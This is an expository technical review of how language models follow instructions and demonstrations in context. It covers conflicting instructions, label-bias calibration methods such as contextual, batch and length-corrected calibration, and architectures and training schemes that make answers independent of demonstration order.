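One sentence can reverse an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that "letter means mouse", and the model tended to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". For each of the 870 word pairs, they also placed one sentence between the redefinition and the query, without saying what it was for.

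Without a redefinition, the sentence barely mattered. In the mouse example, it raised the probability of the ordinary word by about five percentage points. After a redefinition, the effect depended on how the sentence related to it. Goworek and Dubossarsky distinguish four relations, shown here for the redefinition "letter means mouse". (The postman sentences are made-up examples.)

| Relation | Sentence | What the sentence implies | Effect on the answer |
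| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcing | "The letter eats crumbs" | "Letter" means mouse | Almost none; still "letter" |
| Contradicting | "The postman delivered the mouse" | "Mouse" means letter | Reversed, to "mouse" |
| Competing | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse" still means mouse | Reversed, to "mouse" |
| Compatible | "The postman delivered the letter" | "Letter" still means letter | Weaker preference for "letter" |

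Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats a redefinition as evidence open to revision by later text. The pattern fits that description and held under four other wordings of the instruction. But the two reversals are not clear cases of usage overriding an instruction.

In the competing case, the sentence doesn't conflict with the instruction. Someone who agrees to read "letter" as "mouse" can still call a mouse a mouse, so "the tiny gray mouse" remains a correct completion. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their instruction is about how to interpret a word, but their test measures which word the model produces. In the contradicting case, a reader could conclude that the two words have traded meanings, which would mean "letter" is still the right answer and the model's switch to "mouse" is a mistake.

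Repetition could also have caused the two reversals, since in both the model came to prefer the word that appeared in the added sentence. But repetition can't explain everything, because the sentences had little effect without a redefinition, and the compatible sentence made its own word less likely. An experimenter could measure how much repetition contributes by adding a sentence that describes a mouse without using the word. The study covers only one model, which answered without reasoning first.

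### Where the instruction appears

A model that infers intent should rarely change its answer when the instruction moves from above the demonstrations to below them. Experiments with pairs of conflicting instructions suggest that position matters much more than it would for such a model. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models short instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different naming styles for the same data. They varied each instruction's position, the type of message that carried it and the label that named its source. They ran most of the models both with and without reasoning, which gave 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million scored replies.

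When both instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did, and replies followed the later instruction more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. Favoring the later message may be partly sensible, because a user who sends a second instruction has often changed their mind. That doesn't explain why replies favored the first line within a single message, where a change of mind would, if anything, appear in the later line.

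Models also differ in how much they favor the developer. When the developer's instruction came first, in the system prompt, and later lines conflicted with it, Qwen 3 models followed it only 6% to 17% of the time and Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developers above users, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. For 50 of the scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also embedded each instruction in realistic text, such as a developer's prompt of about 200 words. The gpt-oss models then followed the developer's instruction 15 to 30 percentage points less often, while the rates for Qwen models rose in some cases and fell in others. Short test prompts may therefore overstate how often gpt-oss puts the developer's instructions first in practice.

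The models pointed out the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of their replies to a conflicting pair, according to a keyword count. A shop that pasted in the complaint prompt would probably get a column of labels with no sign that its examples disagreed with its instruction.

Laddha and colleagues didn't test demonstrations, so their percentages may not apply here. A similar test would be easy to run, with the instruction "mark complaints as urgent" above the examples in half of the prompts and below them in the other half. The instruction and examples should be in a single message so that whichever comes second doesn't look like a correction.

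### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its intended rules in the Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026. The announcement, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models to understand human intentions as well as interpret specific instructions. The rules also rank sources of instructions in a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

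According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, models should follow both the letter and spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, they should cover the possible readings when they can and seek clarification as needed. They should use context to adjust their answers without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of the request. The Spec criticizes models that follow instructions only literally, but also warns against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

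None of these provisions is specifically about demonstrations, so applying them to the two example prompts takes some inference. If demonstrations count as context, the rule about the details of a request supports the one-sentence answer. For the message about the lamp in the wrong color, an assistant in a chat could cover both readings by marking the message urgent and mentioning that similar messages are labeled routine in the examples. It could not add that note if its answer went to a program that accepts only one word.

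The chain of command is also of limited help when the developer wrote the demonstrations and the user wrote the instruction. The developer ranks higher, but it is rarely clear from a demonstration whether the developer meant to set a limit or a default. Three-sentence answers in a system prompt are probably a default that the user may change, but the user may not be allowed to change priority labels that control which messages the shop's staff see first. A developer can prevent this confusion by stating in a sentence which parts of the examples are fixed.

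Anthropic has a comparable document for Claude, called a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules in OpenAI's Spec. That emphasis doesn't settle whether the lamp is urgent, though it might suggest that Claude has more freedom to judge what a contradictory prompt means.

Published rules also describe intended behavior, which may differ from how models actually behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Such an overall score could hide poor results on contradictory prompts, which are probably a small part of any general test.

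The Spec itself relies partly on examples. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new ones have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. The complaint prompt would be a better example if its query were about the lamp rather than the burning heater, because the instruction and demonstrations alone don't determine the answer to the lamp query.

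## Correcting a model's preference for certain labels

Even when a shop's examples and instructions agree, a model may mark too many messages "urgent" because it favors that label. If the preference is about equally strong for every message, a program can measure it and remove it from the model's label probabilities, without retraining the model. Researchers call this *calibration*. (In statistics, the word usually means matching a model's confidence to its accuracy, which is a separate goal.)

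Calibration can raise accuracy a lot. But a model may give a label often either because it is biased toward that label or because the label is often right, and most calibration methods can't distinguish these cases.

### Where the preferences come from

Besides favoring recent labels, models tend to repeat whichever label is most common in the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four demonstrations of completing a fact, and half of its answers repeated one of the demonstrated answers, although only a quarter should have. When the model sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, its accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated the label it had just seen.

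Models also favor some words before they see any demonstrations. GPT-3 chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the collection had equal numbers of both. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how common the words are in the training text, and found a correlation of 0.67 between a label's frequency on the web and how often the model chose it. Newer evidence makes this explanation less certain. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Where one word was much more common than the other, the models favored the common word in only 7 of 14 cases, which is no better than chance. A model's preference without demonstrations was a better predictor, matching its later preference in 33 of 45 cases.

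The third preference is for labels of a certain length. If a label $y$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, its probability given the query $x$ and the demonstrations $D$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, D, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is at most 1, so longer labels tend to get lower probabilities. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose short topics such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

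### Dividing by a reference

The simpler methods all divide each label's probability by a reference $r(y)$, an estimate of how much the model favors that label whatever the query:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{P(y \mid x, D)}{r(y)}$$

They differ in where the reference comes from. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the demonstrations and replaces the query with a dummy such as "N/A":

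$$r(y) = P(y \mid \text{"N/A"}, D)$$

A dummy has no content, so any preference the model shows must come from the rest of the prompt or from the model itself. Suppose the model gives "N/A" a 0.7 probability of being positive:

| | "positive" | "negative" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "N/A" as the query | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The real query | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real query divided by "N/A" | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| The same, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

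The corrected answer is "negative", because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the real query than for a query with no content. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. Changing the threshold can be enough to fix a prompt. For one film-review prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 would have been 94% accurate with a threshold of 0.68.

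With four demonstrations, contextual calibration raised the smaller GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter version was already at 93.6% on film reviews and gained less than a point, but it rose from 61.0% to 85.9% on newspaper topics. Accuracy also depends on the choice of dummy. With one film review as a demonstration, it was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the dummy, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues therefore average over three dummies.

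Domain-context calibration, from *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), uses random words from the unlabeled texts instead of "N/A". It builds $M$ nonsense texts of average length and averages the model's answers:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j, D)$$

These texts use the vocabulary of film reviews but express no verdict, so the reference can include a label preference that film vocabulary triggers in general. A reference based on "N/A" would not include it.

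Both methods can fail when the input has two parts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, where the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two parts match, so the model leans towards "yes" even though the dummy input was meant to be neutral.

Batch calibration avoids dummies by averaging over $M$ real queries:

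$$r(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_i, D)$$

If "positive" has an average probability of 0.7 in the batch, a review counts as positive only if its own probability of "positive" is above 0.7. Some versions average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives a slightly different threshold. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, using one demonstration per label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

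| Method | Smaller model, all tasks | Smaller model, QNLI | Larger model, all tasks | Larger model, QNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 66.2 | 81.2 | 75.2 | 64.7 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 56.9 | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Domain-context | 65.0 | 65.6 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| Prototypical | 67.7 | 69.8 | 76.1 | 61.0 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 87.9 |

Prototypical calibration fits a bell-shaped cluster to the model's outputs for each label, then gives each query the label of its most likely cluster, without using a reference. This is more flexible but less stable, and it needed over 500 unlabeled queries to settle, whereas batch calibration did well with about ten.

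### Learning the correction from labeled examples

Dividing by a fixed reference moves the threshold but doesn't change how the model ranks the queries. If it thinks an angry review is more likely to be positive than a glowing one, no threshold will get both right. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, treat calibration as a small learning problem. They pick one label as a baseline, labeled 0 here, and let $m_c(x)$ be the log-odds the model gives label $c$ against it. The corrected log-odds are

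$$L_c(x) = w_c\, m_c(x) + b_c$$

Dividing by a reference is the same as fixing every $w_c$ at 1 and setting $b_c = -\log\bigl(r(c)/r(0)\bigr)$. If $w_c$ is learned as well, it can give the model's prediction less weight or, when negative, reverse it.

The method uses the demonstrations as training data. With four of them, it can put two in the prompt and have the model label the other two, then repeat this with other pairs and orders. It fits $w_c$ and $b_c$ by logistic regression. A penalty discourages corrected answers that change with the choice or order of the demonstrations, and a constraint limits how far the corrected answers can move from the model's original ones.

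Across nine datasets and three models with about 7 billion parameters, the method raised the F1 score by an average of 11.1 points over no correction and 7.1 points over batch calibration. With eight demonstrations on SST-5, which grades film reviews from very negative to very positive, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2 7B from 24% to 44%, while the older methods reached 25%. Gundem and colleagues attribute this gain to the method's ability to reverse the model's judgment, since the learned weight for "negative" against "very negative" was −0.19. But a weight that close to zero mostly discards the judgment. The method is also slower than the older ones, which took about 10.5 seconds to process 256 queries with four demonstrations. It took 23 to 135 seconds, depending on how many subsets of the demonstrations it averaged over.

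A learned weight might also help with swapped labels. If a model keeps giving the ordinary label to held-out demonstrations with swapped labels, a negative weight would reverse its answers. This is untested, since the experiments used ordinary labels, and the method could just as easily learn from labels that are wrong by mistake.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, use labeled questions more simply. They take a separate set with equal numbers of each right answer and subtract the average log-probability of each label:

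$$\log P(y \mid x, D) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(y \mid x_i, D)$$

RBCorr needs only about 100 questions to correct a model's preference for certain labels. It was tested on 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, RBCorr raised accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions from 59.0% to 87.9%, compared with 85.5% for batch calibration and 70.8% for contextual calibration. The instruction-tuned version gained only 2.1 points because its accuracy was already 86.6%. On the four subject groups of MMLU, RBCorr changed the base model's accuracy by less than a point, whereas contextual calibration lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points.

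Corrections rarely carry over to a new setting. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections made for one model, dataset or prompt format to another. At least 80% of the benefit remained in 22% of transfers between datasets, and in only 10% of transfers between models or between prompt formats. A developer who rewrites the prompt should therefore measure the model's label preference again.

### When the demonstrations change with every query

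Some systems pick new demonstrations for each query, so the model's preference changes every time. Running dummies with every new set of demonstrations would multiply the cost. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the preference from probabilities that the model computes anyway as it reads the prompt. Just before it reads the label $y_j$ of demonstration $j$, it has already given that label a probability. The surprise is

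$$-\log P(y_j \mid x_j, D_{j-1})$$

where $D_{j-1}$ contains the earlier demonstrations. If the model gave the label a probability of 0.9, the surprise is 0.11, and if it gave 0.1, the surprise is 2.3. Tan and colleagues see each demonstration as evidence about how common the labels are, so a surprising "positive" should raise the model's expectation of further positives more than an unsurprising one. In tests on four two-label datasets, larger surprises did go with larger shifts.

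A small extra network takes the sequence of surprises as input and computes an adjustment $a_y$ for each label, which is added to the label's log-probability. On eight datasets, this raised average accuracy by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5 3B and 3.5 points for the 7B version. Needing labeled queries for training is a drawback, but the network can learn from them to leave a preference unchanged when it helps.

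### Labels of different lengths

An obvious way to correct for length is to replace the product of a label's token probabilities with their geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product. This overcorrects, because the later tokens of a long label are often easy to predict. After "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore also divide by the same quantity for a dummy query:

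$$\frac{P(y \mid x, D)^{1/n}}{P(y \mid \text{dummy}, D)^{1/n}}$$

Some invented numbers show why both steps matter:

| | "Health" | "Business & Finance" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| Geometric mean | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean for the dummy | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Corrected score | 2.0 | 0.87 |

"Health" has the higher product, but "Business & Finance" has the higher geometric mean. The last row shows that the query doubled the score for "Health" and slightly lowered the score for "Business & Finance", so "Health" is the better answer.

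With five demonstrations, this method scored 7.6 F1 points higher on average than the next-best one, over eight datasets and models that included Llama 3.1 70B. It helped most when there were many long labels. On Banking77, which has labels such as "card delivery estimate", it raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 37.8 to 59.5. On newspaper topics, the score fell from 83.8 to 78.0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that the correction was unnecessary in that case because the five demonstrations already showed all four topics. Dividing by the dummy without adjusting for length lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 54.2 to 15.4.

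### When the preference is correct

Batch calibration can introduce errors when one label is more common than the other. Suppose 80% of a batch of reviews are positive, and a model with no unwanted preference gives "positive" an average probability of 0.8. That average is correct because it matches the true share, but batch calibration treats it as a preference and divides each label's probability by that label's average. A review with a 0.7 probability of being positive then scores 0.7 / 0.8 ≈ 0.88 for "positive" and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for "negative", so it is labeled negative even though it is more likely to be positive.

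Here is what that could do to 100 reviews, if the model's probabilities are right:

| Reviews | Probability of "positive" | Truly positive | Errors before correction | Errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.95 | 57 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.80 on average | 80 | 14 | 26 |

Accuracy falls from 86% to 74%, but the share of negative reviews the model catches rises from 8 in 20 to 17 in 20. A company that considers a missed complaint much worse than a false alarm might prefer the corrected answers. It would do better, though, to choose a threshold based on how it weighs those two errors than to get one by accident from the mix of reviews in a batch.

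Gundem and colleagues derive what a complete correction would need. With stars for the true probabilities,

$$P^*(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x, D) \cdot \frac{P^*(x \mid y)}{P(x \mid y, D)} \cdot \frac{P^*(y)}{P(y \mid D)}$$

The middle fraction corrects the model's estimate of what texts with each label look like. The last fraction replaces the model's expected share of each label with the true share, or *base rate*. Methods that only divide by a reference ignore the middle fraction and leave out $P^*(y)$, which amounts to assuming that all labels are equally common. A developer who knows the base rate can easily multiply it back in. For the review at 0.7, this gives 0.7 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.7 for "positive", so the right answer doesn't change.

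This problem doesn't show up on many benchmarks, including the balanced questions Bhatt and Ivanova used, because they contain equal numbers of each label, so a correction that evens out the answers is bound to look good. A variant of batch calibration by Zhou and colleagues suggests that full correction can lower accuracy when the labels are unbalanced. The variant multiplies the correction by a strength $\gamma$, where 0 means no correction and 1 a full one, and learns $\gamma$ from labeled cases. For the smaller PaLM 2, this improved on the full correction by an average of one point, but accuracy on MRPC, a paraphrase task, rose from 68.6% to 74.3%. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so the full correction had probably removed some of a real difference in how common the labels are.

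### Accident or base rate?

Contextual calibration can erase base rates too. Zhao and colleagues say that the ideal answer to "N/A" is 50% positive. But if a random sample of a shop's messages is 80% routine and the next message arrives blank, the best estimate is that it has an 80% chance of being routine. Whether label frequencies in the demonstrations should count as evidence depends on how someone chose them:

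| Source of the demonstrations | What their label frequencies reveal |
| --- | --- |
| A random sample of past cases | The approximate base rate |
| A developer wrote two for each label | Nothing |
| A search program picked cases like the query | Something about this query, but little about the base rate |
| A user collected cases that the model got wrong | Little, and they may be misleading |

If 16 of 20 randomly chosen reviews are positive, a simple estimate of the base rate is (16 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 0.77. If a query's wording is equally likely in positive and negative reviews, the probability of "positive" should be 0.77. If the wording is 20 times as likely in a negative review as in a positive one, the probability should fall to 0.15. So a model that repeats the majority label even for a plainly negative review is defective, regardless of where the demonstrations came from.

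Usually, neither the model nor a calibration method has information about how someone chose the demonstrations. A developer can explain the choice in the prompt, or label 100 random queries and estimate the base rate directly. If the true rate is 80%, that estimate will typically be off by about four percentage points.

### Where calibration doesn't work

All these methods need a fixed list of labels, so they can't correct a summary or an email. They also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial assistants don't provide. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating these probabilities from repeated answers, but expect this to be less precise.

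*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes an alternative that also works for free-form answers. The method makes small, repeated adjustments to the vectors that represent the demonstrations inside the model, so that the model becomes more confident of the demonstrated outputs. On a test of whether models can infer a format from examples, accuracy rose from 17% to 36% for Qwen3 4B but didn't change for Gemma 2 2B. The method needs access to the model's input vectors, which are harder to get than probabilities. It could also make a model more confident of a mistaken label.

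Batch calibration creates its own inconsistency because one user's answer can depend on other users' queries. A review with a score of 0.6 is labeled positive in a batch that averages 0.5 but negative in one that averages 0.7. Small batches are often uneven by chance. When both labels are equally common, about a third of batches of ten have at least seven reviews with the same label.

Calibration doesn't necessarily make answers more consistent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, used numbers as labels, such as 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", and then reversed the numbering. Across five datasets, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 2.9 percentage points and raised the share of answers that changed under the reversal by 3.3 points. Contextual calibration corrects for the model's average preference,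 so it can't do much about preferences that differ from one query to the next.

Guo and Yuan tested the methods on more severe failures, where a model gives nearly every query the same label even though the demonstrations are balanced. For example, when the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost every time. With eight demonstrations, 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair failed this way. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration restored an even split in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36, because in the other nine the probabilities contained no usable information about the query. The length correction did not help in any of the 15 failures they tried it on.

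Three of the five were diffusion language models, which start with placeholders for the whole answer and fill them in over several rounds. Applying contextual calibration before each round repaired only 4 of 96 cases. Some of the 96 needed no repair, but the four successes were uneven. Two models that had called about 90% of reviews "positive" moved to an even split, while another fell only from 96% "easy" to 77%. The preference for "circle" barely changed, and in one case the correction overshot an even split, taking a model from 60% "safe" to 23%. Guo and Yuan didn't try batch calibration inside the rounds, so a better reference might still work.

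## Building and training models to ignore order

Calibration corrects a model's preference for certain labels, but its answers can still change with the order of the demonstrations. The simplest remedy to try is asking the model to ignore the order. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added "please do not consider the order of text when answering" to prompts for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On five datasets, this changed their measure of consistency by at most 0.23 percentage points. The remedies that work take more effort, and most require retraining the model.

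### Averaging over orders

A developer can run the model on the same demonstrations in every order, average the label probabilities and choose the label with the highest average. Rearranging the demonstrations can't change the result, because the set of prompts stays the same. If the model doesn't provide probabilities, the developer can choose the label it outputs most often.

Running a model on every order of $k$ demonstrations can take too long, because there are $k!$ orders. At one second per run, an answer based on all 40,320 orders of eight demonstrations would take over 11 hours.

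In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) reordered the answer options in multiple-choice questions, rather than demonstrations, and measured how much longer it takes to run a model on every order. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma took 358 seconds with one order per question and 8,621 seconds with every order. Voting across the orders raised accuracy from 56.3% to about 60%.

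Averaging over rotations takes fewer runs than averaging over every order. The developer repeatedly moves the first demonstration to the end and runs the model again, so eight demonstrations need only eight runs. But rotations split the 40,320 possible orders into 5,040 groups of eight, and the average is guaranteed to stay the same only for orders in the same group.

Sorting the demonstrations alphabetically guarantees, in a single run, that the user's ordering has no effect, because the model always receives the same prompt. But the alphabetical order may be a bad one, and the model remains as sensitive to order as before. A better compromise is to sort the demonstrations, apply the same 16 rearrangements every time and average the results. This keeps the guarantee but requires 16 runs, and averaging often improves the probabilities only slightly, as the MMLU results earlier showed.

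### Removing order from the architecture

Engineers can also change a model so that information about order never reaches it. Removing the position encodings isn't enough, because one-way attention alone lets a model reconstruct the order. Egressy and Stühmer change both features in four steps:

1. Remove the ordinary position numbers.
2. Let every token in the prompt attend to every other, in both directions.
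3. Number the tokens again, but start every member of an unordered group from the same number.
4. Block attention between different members of the same group.

After the first two steps, the model has lost all word order, so "the critic praised the director" and "the director praised the critic" look the same. The third step restores word order within each member. The fourth prevents a mix-up, which two tiny demonstrations can illustrate:

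| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One demonstration | warm | film | positive |
| The other | cold | film | negative |

Swapping the two labels would leave the same words at the same positions in the prompt, so without the fourth step the model couldn't determine which film was positive. The fourth step ties the label to its review by letting "positive" attend to "warm" but not to "cold".

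The proof that order no longer matters is short. Let $X$ hold the internal states of the tokens, one row per token, and let $P$ be the matrix that moves the rows when members of a group change places. The position numbers and the blocked connections move with the tokens, so the matrix of attention weights $A$ becomes $PAP^\top$. With fixed weights $W_V$, an attention layer then produces

$$(PAP^\top)(PX)W_V = P(AXW_V)$$

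because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix. Every token gets the same state as before, just in a different row. The query's tokens are outside the group and don't move at all, so the answer stays the same.

Egressy and Stühmer trained every version of Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge. The scores after each step are below, in percent. Guessing would give 25%.

| Version | Average accuracy over orders | Right under every order |
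| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Step 1 | 35.7 | 14.8 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| All four steps | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| All four steps, more training | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The extra training used about 10,000 general instructions to help the model adjust to the new design. This training barely helped the ordinary model, which rose to 56.3%. Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons and beat the vote over orders in 16. It needs only one run per question and took 365 seconds to run on ARC-Challenge.

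That run time doesn't account for Set-LLM's need for higher numerical precision. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. To make the guarantee hold in practice, Egressy and Stühmer evaluated all models, including the ordinary one, with 32-bit numbers. Many systems use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, and Set-LLM would lose that saving.

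The new design also changes more than the response to order. On ARC-Challenge, Set-LLM gave the same answer as the ordinary model's majority vote only 68% of the time. A company that switched would get a model with different mistakes and would have to repeat its testing.

### Letting demonstrations inform each other

The Set-LLM experiments reordered only answer options. If the method were applied to demonstrations, its fourth step would stop the four film reviews from attending to one another, although some information could still pass between them through the query. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning* that a design for demonstrations should meet two further requirements.

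The first is *context interdependence*, which means the model can interpret each demonstration in light of the others. The second is *information non-leakage*, which means the model's prediction for a demonstration must not depend on that demonstration's own label. An ordinary model can learn from every label in a training prompt because it predicts each one before reading it. It would learn nothing from predicting a label it could already see.

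Earlier designs each gave up one of these properties:

| Design | What each demonstration can use | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary one-way attention | Earlier demonstrations | Invariance |
| Prefix | All demonstrations, including its own label | Non-leakage |
| Bag of examples | Only itself | Interdependence |

When demonstrations can read each other, a demonstration's own label can reach it through another demonstration, even if the label is hidden from it directly. If the second review has already read the first, it carries the first review's label and can pass it back. InvICL, designed by Fang and colleagues, avoids this by putting every demonstration in the prompt twice. Each first copy attends only to itself. Each second copy attends to the first copies of all the other demonstrations, but not to its own. The query then attends to the second copies, and the position numbers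 treat all demonstrations alike.

Fang and colleagues tested the designs on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, with eight demonstrations and a collection of 142 tasks. They retrained the model briefly for each design. These are average scores over seven ways of dividing the tasks between training and testing:

| Design | All test tasks | Tasks from unseen domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
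| Ordinary | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Prefix | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Bag of examples, best of three versions | 41.4 | 42.0 |
| InvICL | 42.4 | 48.4 |

Shuffling the demonstrations changed 25% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of InvICL's. It still changed 10% of predictions when the model had only the new attention pattern, and 30% when it had only the new position numbers, so the method needs both.

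The half-point gain on all test tasks is within the margin of error. The gain on unseen domains is larger, but nearly three quarters of it comes from two of the seven divisions. Still, the larger gain fits with *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which found that order-invariant models also did better than standard ones on simple mathematical functions when the test data differed from the training data.

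Fang and colleagues' explanation of why non-leakage helps is less certain. When they retrained GPT-2, they scored only its prediction for the final query, so the extra exercises can't explain InvICL's advantage there. Perhaps the leaking design did worse because GPT-2 had originally learned from text in which it never saw a word before predicting it.

InvICL took 22.0 milliseconds per answer, compared with 21.9 for the ordinary model. Doubling the input from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased memory use by 14%. The difference would probably be larger for longer prompts. With $n$ demonstrations, InvICL needs $n^2 + 2n + 1$ attention calculations between whole examples, while an ordinary model needs $n^2/2 + 3n/2 + 1$. For eight demonstrations, InvICL needs 81 and an ordinary model needs 45. The ratio approaches two as $n$ grows.

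### Training on shuffled examples

A developer can also leave the architecture alone and train the model on more orders. The obvious way is to shuffle the demonstrations in the training data, but this works poorly. Chu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on eight orders of each of 2,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Compared with training on one order, accuracy fell from 22.9% to 14.4%. Consistency rose only from 56.8% to 58.0%. (They define consistency as the share of the eight orders that give a question's most common answer, averaged over questions.)

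They conclude that the model learned to give the same wrong answers for the sake of consistency. That seems unlikely, because this training rewards only the correct answer and never compares one order with another. A simpler explanation, which their appendix also mentions, is overfitting. With eight copies of each problem and three passes through the data, the model saw every problem 24 times instead of three. Training on one order for 24 passes would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from repetition.

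A milder form of shuffling did less harm. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with the demonstrations in a new random order at each step, without adding copies. With four demonstrations, the average score on new tasks fell from 59.7 to 57.7, but the score under the worst order rose from 30.6 to 31.8.

### Training on the hardest orders

Random shuffling spends much of its time on orders that the model already handles well. PEARL looks for the difficult ones by training a second, smaller network alongside the language model. The two take turns:

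1. The second network reads a training prompt and its answer, and estimates how much harder the prompt would become if each pair of demonstrations changed places.
2. It converts these estimates into probabilities for which demonstration goes in which position, and draws an order.
3. The language model tries to produce the right answer from the reordered prompt.
4. The second network adjusts its weights to make the language model's loss larger, and the language model adjusts its own to make the loss smaller.

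Let $\theta$ stand for the language model's weights, $\phi$ for the second network's, and $\Pi$ for the order it proposes. The language model has to predict the answer $y$ from the query $x$ and the demonstrations $p$ in that order. The goal is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\ell(\theta;\, \Pi \cdot p,\, x,\, y)\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. An extra penalty keeps the second network from blending the demonstrations together instead of choosing a definite order. After training, the developer discards the second network, so answering a query costs no more than before.

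The experiment used 1,950 training examples from 13 tasks and 100 test examples from each of four other tasks. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with a reference answer. "Worst" is the score from the lowest-scoring order for each query. For the rows with 8 and 64 demonstrations, the training prompts contained five demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst | PEARL, average | PEARL, worst |
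| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 63.1 | 39.6 |
| 8 | 61.8 | 21.3 | 66.5 | 29.7 |
| 64 | 68.1 | 20.6 | 70.4 | 28.2 |

PEARL improves every score, but most of the order sensitivity remains. With four demonstrations, the gap between the average and worst scores shrinks from 29.1 points to 23.5. Part of the benefit seems to come from better training in general, since PEARL also raises the average.

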